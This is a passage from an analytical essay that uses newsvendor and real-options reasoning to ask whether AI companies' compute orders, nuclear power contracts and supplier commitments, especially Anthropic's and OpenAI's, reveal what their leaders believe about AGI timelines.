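| $2 | **150** | 150 | 150 | −50 | **110** |
| $2 | 500 | 500 | −200 | −400 | 40 |
| $3 | 33 | 67 | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| $3 | 100 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 160 |
| $3 | **333** | 667 | −33 | −233 | **207** |

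The larger order is frightening to sign because it has a 20% chance of losing $233 billion and also loses money in the middle case. It still has the best average outcome because the top case pays so well.

The company's order rises from $150 billion to $333 billion only because its margins change, but an outsider might conclude that it has become more confident about AGI. Companies with different beliefs can also place the same order. With $2 of revenue per dollar of compute, a company should order for the top case only if it thinks that case is more than 50% likely, so a company that gives it a 45% chance and one that rules it out could both order $150 billion. This weakens Patel's inference, because a purchase that fits a ten-year timeline may fit a two-year timeline equally well.

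With three cases, the probability needed to justify ordering for the top one is 1 divided by the revenue per dollar of compute. Anthropic's results show how hard it is to know which revenue figure to use. In the second quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). That is $2.07 of revenue per dollar of compute, so the top case would have to be at least 48% likely. In the third quarter, compute rose to 58% of revenue, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). That lowers revenue to $1.72 per dollar of compute and raises the required probability to 58%.

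But these figures include research. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion and says less than a third went on serving customers. Revenue over the same period was $16.3 billion, so each dollar spent on serving customers brought in more than $5. If Anthropic could serve extra customers without doing extra research, it should have ordered for the top case even if it thought that case only 20% likely. The right threshold is probably somewhere between 20% and 58%. As Patel pointed out, a company that stopped training new models would soon lose its customers, but it doesn't have to double its research every time its sales double. Without knowing where in that range the threshold falls, we can't learn much about Amodei's beliefs from the size of his orders.

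### What the model leaves out

The newsvendor can keep selling papers after a bad day, but an AI company that orders too much compute can go bankrupt. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, and its stock market listing in November raised about $81 billion more. A loss of $233 billion would exceed the total of about $212 billion. A company in the example with $100 billion to lose could safely order no more than $200 billion of compute. At $3 of revenue per dollar, this limit would cut its average profit from $207 billion to $180 billion, a small reduction in exchange for removing the risk of ruin. A company that accepted a 20% risk of ruin every year would have only about a one-in-three chance of lasting five years.

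A founder who cared only about his own wealth might still order too much computing power, since suppliers would bear part of the loss. Amodei has another reason to want Anthropic to survive, because he thinks AI will be safer if his company is among the leaders.

Competition is a reason to order more. A customer who can't get enough of Claude may switch to ChatGPT and stay there, so buying too little can cost the company future profits as well as today's. This is the strongest form of Patel's remark about a competitor with a trillion dollars of compute. If each dollar of missing compute cost the company $1 of profit now and another $1 later, the target in the $2 example would rise from 50% to 67%, and the best order would rise from $150 billion to $500 billion.

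Resale has a similar effect, because companies can rent out the spare compute that the model assumes is worthless. In May 2026 Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis built by Musk's xAI. An analyst quoted in *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) thought the deal could bring in $3 billion to $4 billion a year for SpaceX, which had bought xAI. In the $2 example, a company that could recover more than a third of what it paid for spare compute should order for the top case. This weakens Amodei's claim that no hedge could save an overbuyer. But resale works best when the buyer has misjudged only the demand for its own products. If revenue is late across the industry, every AI company will try to rent out chips at once, and the price will collapse just when they need the money.

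A company can also use spare compute for research, but Amodei thinks diminishing returns limit the value of doing so. Each doubling of research compute brings roughly the same improvement but costs twice as much as the last. If the company in his example raised research from 50% of its compute to 70%, it would spend another $20 billion and get 1.4 times as much research compute, or about half a doubling. He thinks the money might be better spent on serving customers or hiring better engineers.

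Patel said it felt strange to be convincing Amodei to believe in AI progress. He argued that even a small improvement to a genius might be worth a great deal, which is hard to dispute if AI systems are about to take over AI research. Anthropic's prospectus makes that takeover of research part of the company's plan. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. A company that believes this should value spare compute highly, and so should worry less about buying too much.

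Anthropic's behavior in 2026 was closer to Patel's argument than to Amodei's example. Amodei had said that when demand exceeded the forecast, customers would squeeze out research. Demand far exceeded the forecast, yet research still got most of the compute. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives figures that put the customers' share at about a fifth, even lower than Downing does. Anthropic rationed paying customers to protect research, as one would expect from managers who think the next model matters more than this year's sales. This rationing is better evidence of sincerity than the total compute the company bought, but it isn't conclusive, since fear of falling behind OpenAI would also explain it.

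Scarce supply also limits how much a believer can buy. *Dylan Patel* (Patel, 2026), an August interview with a chip analyst, discusses more than $10 trillion of AI capital spending across all companies by the end of the decade. So the $10 trillion order that Amodei dismissed would have used up most of what the world is likely to build by 2030. Lack of financing is a weaker excuse for buying less. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on leading AI companies' compute.

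### How the bet has gone so far

Three months after the interview, Amodei told a conference audience that Anthropic had tried to plan for tenfold annual growth "and yet we saw 80x", as VentureBeat reported. That rate is annualized, so revenue roughly tripled in the first quarter. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that revenue rose from an annual rate of $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April and $47 billion by late May.

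Anthropic had bought too little compute and had to buy more at short notice, which costs more than ordering ahead. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found $5.0 billion of such purchases in a single quarter. The shortage also hurt customers. In a November survey cited by the technology analyst Nick Patience, 62% of companies using Claude said usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% of those using ChatGPT.

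But then growth slowed. Revenue rose 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, or about 4.4-fold a year. At that pace, Anthropic would end 2026 with annual revenue somewhat above $100 billion, almost exactly what Amodei's tenfold curve implied, but would end 2027 at roughly $500 billion instead of $1 trillion. A company that had ordered $1 trillion a year of compute in February 2026 would be heading for the disaster he described. Anthropic has lost billions of dollars and some goodwill by buying too little compute, but it would have lost hundreds of billions by overbuying on that scale.

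Anthropic's revenue understates demand, just as a newsvendor's sales do when she sells out by noon. Mowshowitz blames much of the slowdown on disappointing models and a strong competitor, but customers who had reached their limits couldn't have spent more. In November, Amodei told CNBC that it was difficult to predict how much compute Anthropic would need, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says predicting compute demand is difficult* (2026).

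### Which purchases fit which timeline

The diffusion lag has more effect on when a believer should buy compute than on whether they should. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the geniuses arrive in 2027, a 30% chance that they arrive in 2028 and a 20% chance that they come later. Suppose they also think that, once the geniuses arrive, the company's revenue has a 40% chance of reaching $1 trillion within one year, a 40% chance of taking two years and a 20% chance of taking longer. The chance of $1 trillion by 2028 is then 50% × 40%, or 20%, and the chance by 2029 is (50% × 80%) + (30% × 40%), or 52%. If a dollar of compute supports $2 of revenue, an order breaks even at a 50% chance, so this person shouldn't order for $1 trillion of revenue in 2028 but should, just barely, for 2029. Data centers take one to two years to obtain, so they didn't need to sign the 2029 order in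 February 2026.

So Patel's question about 2029 was a better test than his question about 2027. 22V Research expects Anthropic to have 30 gigawatts by the end of the decade. At Amodei's prices, that would cost $300 billion to $450 billion a year. At $2 of revenue per dollar spent on computing power, it would support $600 billion to $900 billion of revenue. Amodei expects three or perhaps four companies to share the market, and he says the industry's revenue will reach the low trillions by 2030. If it does, one of those companies would need about 30 gigawatts.

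The table applies the same reasoning to some of the leaders' stated timelines, assuming a diffusion lag of one to two years. A "giant order" is a non-cancelable order that would pay for itself only if the company's revenue reached about $1 trillion.

| Stated timeline | When the revenue might follow | Too much, too early | Too little, too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 (Altman, August 2026) | End of 2027 to end of 2028 | A giant order starting in early 2027 | Reaching 2027 with no large increase booked for 2028 |
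| Mid-2027 to mid-2028 (Amodei) | Mid-2028 to mid-2030 | A giant order starting in 2027 | Reaching 2028 with no large increase booked for 2029 or 2030 |
| Late 2028 to late 2029 (Hassabis) | Late 2029 to late 2031 | A giant order starting before late 2029, unless Google's other businesses could use it | Reaching 2029 with no large increase booked for 2030 or 2031 |
| About ten years away | Late 2030s | Any giant order for this decade | Nothing beyond failing to meet ordinary demand |

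As with the dangerous contract in the earlier example, signing a giant order for the late 2020s would reveal much more than not signing one. Not signing shows only that the company's managers don't think enormous revenue by a particular date is likely enough to stake the company on. Someone could be nearly certain of AGI by 2028 and still agree with them.

Options to buy compute later would be more revealing. A company in the $2 example that has ordered $150 billion of compute might pay a 10% fee, or $35 billion, for the right to add another $350 billion if demand takes off. The extra profit would then be $350 billion, so the option is worth buying for anyone who thinks demand is more than 10% likely to take off. A believer who put the chance at 40% should be eager to buy it, and someone who expected AGI in ten years should refuse.

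Suppliers sometimes sell such flexibility even when compute is scarce. Cape Fear Advisors found that Anthropic can leave its contracts with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, which lets it prepare for high demand without risking the company if that demand doesn't come. But SpaceX can leave on the same notice, so Anthropic could lose the compute when it needs it most.

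## Why build for decades if AGI is a few years away

Companies that buy nuclear electricity get much less flexibility than Anthropic has with SpaceX. They usually commit for 15 to 25 years. If their leaders expect AGI by 2029, it is hard to see why they would agree now to buy electricity for 2045, or help pay for a reactor that won't run until the 2030s. By 2045, AGI might have made an AI company enormously rich, bankrupted it, or led to a much cheaper source of power.

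### The nuclear contracts

Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google have signed such deals. The table lists the main ones and, for comparison, one by the retailer Walmart. A large reactor produces about 1,000 megawatts (MW), or one gigawatt.

| Buyer | Supplier | Signed or announced | Length | Size | When the power is due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Constellation (Three Mile Island) | September 2024 | 20 years | 835 MW | Second half of 2027 |
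| Amazon | Talen (Susquehanna) | June 2025 | Through 2042 | 1,920 MW | In stages, all by 2032 |
| Meta | Constellation (Clinton) | 2025 | 20 years | 1,121 MW | From June 2027 |
| Meta | Vistra (three plants) | January 2026 | 20 years | Over 2,100 MW, plus 433 MW from upgrades | Upgrades in the early 2030s |
| Meta | TerraPower (new reactors) | January 2026 | – | 690 MW, with rights to 2,100 MW more | 2032 at the earliest, the rest by 2035 |
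| Google | Constellation (upgrades to 11 reactors) | October 2026 | 20 years | 890 MW | 2028 to 2032 |
| Google | Constellation (existing plants) | October 2026 | 15 years | 2,700 MW | – |
| Walmart | Constellation (Dresden) | June 2026 | 15 to 20 years | 176 MW | Between 2029 and 2032 |

Constellation is restarting the Crane nuclear reactor, closed since 2019, to fulfill its contract with Microsoft. Constellation (2024) called the contract its largest-ever power purchase agreement. Two years later the work was ahead of schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). The reactor's old license ran only to 2034, so Constellation will need an extension of about 13 years to supply Microsoft for the full term. The restart could still go wrong. ABC News' *US reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing demand, power data centers* (2026)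 notes that no commercial reactor is known to have generated electricity again after its owner started decommissioning it.

Amazon's 2025 contract with Talen Energy is worth about $18 billion over 17 years, according to the law firm that advised Talen (Cozen O'Connor, *guiding your historic deals*). In September 2026, Amazon signed another contract, for 190 MW over 20 years, to support an expansion of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland (Walton 2026, *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM*). Google signed two contracts with Constellation within a week. Constellation itself is investing more than $4.3 billion in the upgrades, according to *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (World Nuclear News 2026).

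Meta's plans extend furthest into the 2030s. Meta (2026) described deals supporting up to 6.6 gigawatts by 2035, including reactors by TerraPower and Oklo, which are developing new designs. In October the Energy Department awarded Vistra a $4.2 billion loan for its reactor upgrades (*US Nuclear Operators Pursue Reactor Uprates as AI Electricity Demand Surges*, 2026). Mason reported in November that Meta had paid Oklo in advance for electricity and that Oklo was using the money to buy uranium fuel (*Meta Platforms Prepayment Backs Oklo's HALEU Fuel Deals*, 2026). Oklo's first reactors for Meta may start as early as 2030.

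### Why a believer might sign

Google's reactor schedule is consistent with Hassabis's AGI timeline. If he is right, revenue from AGI should follow between late 2029 and late 2031, allowing for the time it takes to spread through the economy. Google's upgraded reactors should come into service between 2028 and the end of 2032. A company that believed Hassabis would want a great deal of electricity in those years.

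Electricity could also be worth more after AGI. An AI that can do an engineer's job should earn its operator something like an engineer's pay, and a company could run as many copies as its chips and power supply allowed. The main counterargument is that AGI might design chips and software that do the same work with a tenth of the electricity. Demand for power would then fall unless people wanted at least ten times as much work from AI. They might, since cheaper computing has usually led people to use much more of it, but nobody knows if that would hold for AGI.

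A company can afford to contract for more electricity than it ends up needing because electricity costs so little compared with chips. Amazon's contract with Talen comes to about $1 billion a year for up to 1.9 gigawatts, while a gigawatt of computing capacity costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year at Amodei's prices. If each dollar of compute supports $2 of revenue, a company that has no electricity for a gigawatt of chips gives up at least $10 billion a year in profit. By the same reasoning as in the newsvendor problem, the company should sign for a gigawatt of electricity if the chance of needing it is above 1 in 11, or 9%, even if the electricity cost $1 billion a year and the company could not resell it.

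The suppliers also want long contracts. Upgrading a reactor means replacing turbines, generators and control systems, and the owner earns the money back over decades. Corio (2026), in *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants*, says Google offers Constellation the "long-term revenue certainty" it needs to invest. Corio runs energy purchasing at Google and has an interest in presenting the deal well, but other buyers' terms support the explanation. Nuclear News' *Second-quarter updates from Constellation* (2026) reported that all the long-term nuclear contracts Constellation signed that quarter ran for 15 to 20 years. One was with Walmart, mainly to power a distribution center in Illinois. A buyer who wants nuclear power for only five years may not find a seller.

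If AGI comes late, the electricity will still be useful. Google, Amazon and Microsoft could use it for their existing large cloud businesses or sell some of it, since homes and factories will need electricity whatever happens to AI. Amazon can take Talen's electricity to other sites in Pennsylvania, so it isn't relying on the data center campus beside the plant. Electricity will also be as useful in 2040 as it is today, unlike chips, which fall behind newer models within a few years.

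Finally, an early buyer may get a connection to the grid that a later one can't. Constellation asked in 2025 to reconnect Three Mile Island, and the regional grid operator, PJM, found that the lines needed to carry all of the plant's power might not be ready until after 2030. Constellation avoided the delay by transferring 760 megawatts of connection rights from two old units at another plant, as World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026) explains. The number of old plants with rights to spare is limited. PJM expects AI to add about 30 gigawatts to peak demand by 2030, while upgrades to every suitable reactor in the country would supply only three to eight gigawatts.

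Some of the reasons have nothing to do with AGI. The companies have promised to use clean energy, and voters blame data centers for rising electricity bills. In its announcement, Corio stresses that other customers won't pay for the upgrades.

### A worked example

Suppose an asset costs $100 million and will earn $10 million a year for 20 years. The company could earn 8% a year on its money elsewhere, so it values $10 million due in a year at $10 million ÷ 1.08, or $9.3 million, and later payments at progressively less. The total value of all 20 payments, in millions of dollars, is

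10 × (1 − 1.08⁻²⁰) ÷ 0.08 = 98

This is slightly less than the asset costs, so the company shouldn't buy it.

Now suppose there is a 50% chance of AGI at the end of year 3. If AGI comes, there is a 60% chance that the asset will earn $30 million a year from then on and a 40% chance that it will earn nothing, perhaps because a rival has won the whole market. The first three years are worth $25.8 million either way. After that the asset earns $10 million a year without AGI and an average of $18 million with it, so the overall average is $14 million. Each $1 million a year over the last 17 years is worth $7.24 million today. The asset's expected value is therefore

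25.8 + (14 × 7.24) = 127

A purchase that was narrowly not worth making is now clearly worthwhile, even with a 20% chance that the asset will be worthless after three years.

The asset has to earn an average of $10.25 million a year after year 3 to break even. The table shows some combinations of beliefs and the value each implies.

| Chance of AGI after year 3 | Chance that AGI helps the asset | Expected value ($ million) |
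|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 98 |
| 3% | 60% | 100 |
| 50% | 20% | 84 |
| 50% | 35% | 100 |
| 50% | 60% | 127 |
| 100% | 60% | 156 |

A manager who thinks AGI would probably help the asset needs only a 3% chance of AGI to justify buying it. A manager who thinks AGI would have only a 20% chance of helping should refuse, and the case for refusing gets stronger as AGI seems more likely. Timing matters less. If the 50% chance of AGI came at the end of year 10 instead of year 3, the asset would still be worth $111 million. So the purchase mostly shows what managers think AGI would do to the asset's value, and very little about when they expect AGI.

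If the company could earn $5 million a year by renting out the asset in the bad outcome, a 22% chance that AGI helps would be enough to justify the purchase, instead of 35%.

Interest rates could have the opposite effect. If people expected AGI to make them much richer, they would have less reason to save, while companies would compete to borrow for new data centers and factories. Both would raise rates, which would reduce the present value of earnings many years away. If the rate rose from 8% to 15% whenever AGI arrived, the asset in the example would be worth $105 million instead of $127 million. At about 17.6% it would only break even, and at 20% it would be worth $96 million.

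A nuclear contract protects the buyer from much of this, because the buyer normally pays for electricity as it arrives. At 8%, paying $10.2 million a year for 20 years is equivalent to paying $100 million today. A company that paid by the year would still expect to gain about $14 million if rates jumped to 20%, because the higher rate would reduce the value of its later payments as well as its later earnings. High rates are a bigger risk for the plant's owner, which spends its money at the start and recovers it slowly.

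### The case for waiting

The example assumes that the company has to buy now or never. In *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck argue that most companies can also wait and learn more. They treat an opportunity to invest as a "real option", similar to a financial option, which gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a set price. A company that could build a power plant likewise can build it but doesn't have to. Once it builds, it has used up that option and can't get all its money back if things go badly.

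Dixit and Pindyck conclude that an investment must be worth at least its cost plus the value of the option to wait, which the company gives up by investing. Greater uncertainty makes this option more valuable, because a company that waits can still benefit from good news and can avoid losses after bad news. So uncertainty about AGI, which made the asset in the example look better, is also a reason to delay buying it.

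Suppose the company has room for only one such asset and can wait until the end of year 3, when it will know whether AGI has arrived and whether AGI helps. It will buy only if both are true, which has a 30% chance. It would then pay $100 million for an asset worth $295 million, a gain of $195 million. After allowing for the 30% chance and the three-year delay, waiting is worth $46 million today. Buying now has an expected gain of only $27 million, so the company should wait.

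People who expect AGI soon can have more reason to delay a long-term investment than people who expect it much later. If the asset would make money in the meantime, waiting three years to see whether AGI arrives gives up less income than waiting 15. To this extent, the critics are right that long commitments fit poorly with short timelines.

But waiting works only if the company can still get the asset afterward on similar terms. If AGI made the asset valuable, other companies would want one too. The company in the example should buy now if it expects the price to rise above about $180 million after AGI, or if late buyers would have to wait a little over four years longer than early ones. Buyers of nuclear power could well face such a delay. Microsoft signed in 2024 and should have its electricity in 2027, because an old reactor was available. Meta signed with TerraPower in January 2026 and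 will wait until at least 2032 for a new one. Once companies have claimed all the plants that owners can restart or upgrade, later buyers will have to wait for new reactors, though AGI might shorten that wait by speeding up construction and licensing.

Companies can also sign deals that let them put off some decisions. Meta is funding two TerraPower units and has the right to electricity from up to six more, so it can decide later how much of the larger project it wants. Amazon has options to extend its contract with Talen beyond 2042. It is also taking part in a $500 million deal to develop five gigawatts of nuclear projects by 2039, according to KTVU's *Meta inks nuclear power deal with Constellation Energy*. That date is a decade after most leaders' AGI forecasts, but even if Amazon paid the entire $500 million, it would be only a quarter of 1% of its planned capital spending for 2026,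 which a company can easily spend on a future it considers unlikely.

### Which long commitments would reveal a belief

Like Google's contract in Iowa, most of these deals would also make sense for someone who doesn't expect AGI soon. Microsoft and Amazon, whose chief executives give no date for AGI, have signed contracts about as long as Google's, and so has Walmart, which isn't trying to build AGI. If 90% of companies with sincere leaders and 85% of companies with insincere ones would sign such a contract, seeing one should raise an observer's confidence that a leader is sincere from 50% to only 51%. The contracts therefore give little support to either the companies' defenders or critics who cite them as proof of doubt.

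The size of a contract is more informative than its length. Google's two deals with Constellation cover about 20 times as much power as Walmart's, so Google evidently expects to run a huge amount of computing in the 2030s, but it would also need that for popular, ordinary AI products. Meta's advance payment to Oklo is better evidence than a promise to pay on delivery, since Meta may not get the money back if Oklo fails. The payment suggests that Meta expects to want more electricity in the 2030s, but not that it expects AGI.

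Delivery dates might reveal more about timelines. A company that expected AGI in 2028 should be willing to pay much more for electricity delivered in 2027 than in 2032, while a company that expected steady growth should care less about the delivery date. Most of the new nuclear capacity in these deals will arrive in 2028 or later, which fits Hassabis's forecast better than Altman's. This is weak evidence too, because a company in a hurry can get power from gas while it waits for reactors.

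Some long commitments would be much harder to reconcile with a short timeline, especially if their value depends on people continuing to do office work much as they do now. Suppose an office building costs $100 million and would earn $10.5 million a year in rent for 20 years if nothing changed. At an 8% discount rate it is worth $103 million, so someone who doesn't expect AGI should buy it. Now suppose AGI at the end of year 3 would reduce the rent to an average of $4 million a year, because companies would need fewer human employees. A manager who thought this had a 50% chance of happening would value the building at about $80 million, and anyone who put the chance above about 7% shouldn't buy it.

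We could therefore infer much about the buyer's timeline from the office building, but almost nothing from the asset in the earlier example. The usual justifications for a nuclear contract wouldn't do much to explain the purchase either. A company that needs desks for a growing staff can often get a lease that is short or can be ended early. If AGI arrived, the buyer couldn't count on subletting the building, because other companies would be trying to get rid of their offices too. The buyer could still argue that AGI will create enough new businesses to raise demand for offices, but that would be an unusual view for someone who also expects AI to do most intellectual work.

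An AI company would raise similar doubts if it bought an outsourcing firm, whose employees answer customers' calls or process invoices, at a price that would take 15 years of steady profits to earn back. Paying a high price for a software business that charges its customers for each employee who uses the product would raise them too. The buyer might have an innocent reason, such as wanting to sell AI to the firm's customers. In that case, it should have a plan to replace the old business within a few years, and the price should make sense without any profits from the old business after that.

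## What OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have signed for

Google or Amazon could easily absorb the loss from buying the wrong office building or too much nuclear electricity. OpenAI and Anthropic have less room for mistakes, because most of their money came from investors and neither has an older business to cover losses. Their chief executives also predict earlier dates for AGI than most of their peers. So does Musk, although his AI company, xAI, now belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX, which has other income. If contracts can reveal what AI leaders believe about timelines, these three companies' contracts should be the most informative.

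### What a headline figure counts

Suppose an AI company announces that it will spend $100 billion on compute by 2030. This is a target that the company can abandon without owing anything, though doing so might be embarrassing. It has signed contracts for up to $60 billion, with a minimum payment of $40 billion that it owes even if it doesn't use the capacity. Of that $40 billion, $15 billion is rent on unfinished data centers, which the company will owe only if the supplier delivers them. So the company is certain to owe only $25 billion. If it goes bankrupt with $10 billion in the bank, its suppliers and their lenders will lose the remaining $15 billion of the $25 billion.

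A newspaper could accurately report any of these figures as the company's "compute commitments". The $100 billion figure binds the company to almost nothing, so it is weak evidence of what managers believe. The $25 billion figure is better evidence, but less than half of it is money the company itself could lose.

### OpenAI's moving total

In November 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next eight years. Its revenue was then about $20 billion a year. The $1.4 trillion included both contracts and looser agreements. OpenAI's cloud contracts with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, as reported that autumn, came to $588 billion. Much of the rest was plans to install chips, including a letter of intent with Nvidia for 10 gigawatts.

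In February 2026 OpenAI gave investors a much lower target of about $600 billion by 2030. A presentation it prepared in July for a computing deal put the total higher, at about $856 billion from 2026 to 2030, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

The totals cover different periods, so they need to be compared per year. Altman's $1.4 trillion is $175 billion a year over eight years. The February target was lower, at about $120 billion a year over five years, and the July figure is $171 billion a year. By July, then, OpenAI had almost returned to its original pace. Stan cautions that the February figure was for compute and the July one for "computing power and infrastructure", so part of the increase may come from the broader category.

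None of these totals is what OpenAI owes. It hasn't published the minimum payments or cancellation terms for most of its contracts, and as a private company it doesn't have to. If it lists its shares in 2027, its prospectus should describe the most important contracts. Until then, outsiders can't tell how much of the $856 billion it is obliged to pay.

The July presentation also forecast revenue of $350 billion in 2030, up from about $36 billion in 2026. That growth of about 77% a year would be exceptional for an ordinary company, but $350 billion seems small for a company with AGI. It is 0.7% of the roughly $50 trillion a year that employers pay people, and AGI as OpenAI defines it could do most of those people's work. A month after the presentation, Altman gave the end of 2026 as his date for AGI. Even if customers took two years to start paying for AGI at scale, the revenue should be arriving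 by the end of 2028, before the year of the forecast.

So the forecast seems to describe a future in which AGI comes late or earns OpenAI surprisingly little. Defenders can reply that a company shows investors only what they will believe. That is plausible here, because the other party to the computing deal mainly needed to know that OpenAI could pay its bills, and a $5 trillion forecast would have made them trust the other numbers less. Altman might also expect competition to keep the price of AGI low.

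OpenAI's suppliers can see how much compute it wants to buy, even if it hides its hopes from them. If its revenue grows at a steady rate to $350 billion, it will total about $760 billion over the five years, $96 billion less than the compute bill alone. Spending that much would be foolish for a company that expected its revenue to level off at $350 billion, so OpenAI's managers must expect much more revenue after 2030, or more before then than they told its suppliers. This supports the defenders' reply, but it doesn't show that the managers expect AGI, since any start-up that expects rapid growth to continue will spend ahead of its revenue. If 70% of sincere leaders and 90% of insincere ones would present a forecast like OpenAI's, an observer who was 50% confident in a leader's sincerity should become 44% confident after seeing such a forecast.

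If revenue fell short, OpenAI's partners would lose money too. In July, OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it took in between 2026 and 2030, down from the $305 billion it forecast in May. The expected deficit shrank even though the compute bill was much larger than February's target. Stan attributes this to OpenAI's partners financing much of the construction.

### Reconciling Anthropic's figures

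Anthropic's contracts are much easier to study because it had to describe them in the prospectus for its November listing. Press accounts published within three weeks of one another still put its commitments at anywhere from $475 billion to $900.9 billion, mostly because they differ in what they include.

Kahn's $475 billion covers cloud contracts. Of this, $389.9 billion is for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and the rest is for smaller companies such as Nscale and Lambda, which rent out Nvidia chips. Anthropic will also pay $125.2 billion over five years for chips that it leases through Broadcom, and it expects to spend up to $150 billion on extra Google chips between 2028 and 2031. With the cloud contracts, these come to $750 billion, the other figure that newspapers often used. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports the Wall Street Journal's breakdown of an earlier draft, which reached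 $750 billion using a slightly different calculation and listed the last $150 billion as still under negotiation. Forlini reaches a total of $542 billion to $567 billion by adding the extra Google chips to a smaller group of contracts worth $417 billion.

On November 2 Anthropic put the total of all its signed purchases and leases at $895.4 billion, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). An amendment on November 10 raised the total to $900.9 billion, with payments stretching to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The increase from $750 billion is mostly because the new total covers more of its commitments, though Anthropic also signed for more between filings, and Google's minimum alone rose by $6.8 billion in a week.

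The table shows the largest contracts. The terms come mainly from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). For Microsoft's minimum, the table uses a later figure from the final prospectus, which *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic could avoid paying |
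|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leased Google chips) | $125.2 billion in rent | Five years | – |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | It can't by using less, since it must make up any shortfall |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | By giving 90 days' notice, from January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
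| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86 billion | – | $34.9 billion lapses if Lambda can't lease a site |
| Microsoft | At least $47.2 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaches the contract or doesn't deliver |

### How much of it Anthropic must pay

Cape Fear Advisors found that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion was conditional or could be terminated. That leaves 76% that Anthropic must pay if its suppliers deliver. The true figure is probably lower, because the $213.8 billion doesn't seem to include most of the SpaceX contract. Only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion falls due before October 2027, yet Anthropic could be free of both SpaceX agreements by the end of May 2027, and SpaceX payments for June through September alone would exceed $12 billion.

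If Anthropic ended its SpaceX contract as early as it could, it would pay very roughly $30 billion, a quarter of the maximum. Treating the other $90 billion as optional reduces the binding share of Anthropic's commitments to about two-thirds.

Losing Claude's customers would not by itself free Anthropic from paying much of the conditional money. It escapes those payments if a supplier can't get the financing, the site or the permits, and such failures may be common. Parekh counts at least 47 large American data center projects that developers or governments delayed, withdrew or blocked in 2026. In October, Musk wrote that lenders had almost stopped funding companies that depended on AI data centers for their revenue. He rents out data centers himself, so he benefits if customers doubt his smaller competitors.

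Anthropic's customers have promised it far less than it has promised its suppliers. In June, customers had signed for about $10.8 billion of future purchases. By November, Anthropic had promised suppliers 83 times that amount. About 80% of its $16.28 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and Kahn notes that many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Two customers accounted for around a fifth of first-half revenue. Parekh reports that Microsoft and Meta had already reduced their spending on Claude.

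### Would late AGI ruin Anthropic?

At the pace of its first-half revenue, Anthropic would need almost 28 years to take in the $900.9 billion it has signed for. At the pace of the third quarter, when revenue reached $17.0 billion, it would need 13 years. The payments are spread over 19 years. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. The payments average $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, and $30 billion a year after that.

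These figures can be used to estimate what would happen if Anthropic stopped growing. In the third quarter its revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. Its costs, excluding compute and a special charge for matching employees' donations, were equivalent to about $23 billion a year. It had about $212 billion after its listing. The estimate assumes that Anthropic keeps paying those costs, pays for everything it has signed for, buys no other compute and raises no more money.

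| Annual revenue | Cash used, year to September 2027 | Cash used per year after that | When the money runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $68 billion (no growth) | $26 billion | $72 billion | Spring 2030 |
| $34 billion (half the customers' spending disappears) | $59 billion | $106 billion | Early 2029 |
| $140 billion from October 2027 | $26 billion | About zero | It doesn't |

This rough estimate may overstate Anthropic's costs, because it includes conditional contracts that may never require payment. It may also overstate revenue, because a company that bought no extra compute might struggle to keep its customers. But it suggests that Anthropic could survive several years without growth, and that it would cover its costs if its revenue, which grew 47% in the third quarter, slightly more than doubled.

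Anthropic doesn't need AGI to pay its bills, though it would be in serious trouble if ordinary demand for AI stalled for years. Its contracts therefore differ from the one in the earlier example, which would bankrupt a company if AGI came late. Someone who expected Claude to be a very successful programming and office tool could have signed the same contracts. If 80% of sincere leaders and 60% of insincere ones would sign them, the contracts should raise confidence in a leader's sincerity from 50% to 57%.

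In December 2025 Amodei said that Anthropic planned its compute around a low-growth scenario, at about the 10th percentile, meaning he thought there was about a 90% chance that revenue would be higher. If the company still follows that rule, outsiders can infer from its contracts how much revenue its managers think it will almost certainly reach, but not whether they think the best case is $300 billion or $3 trillion.

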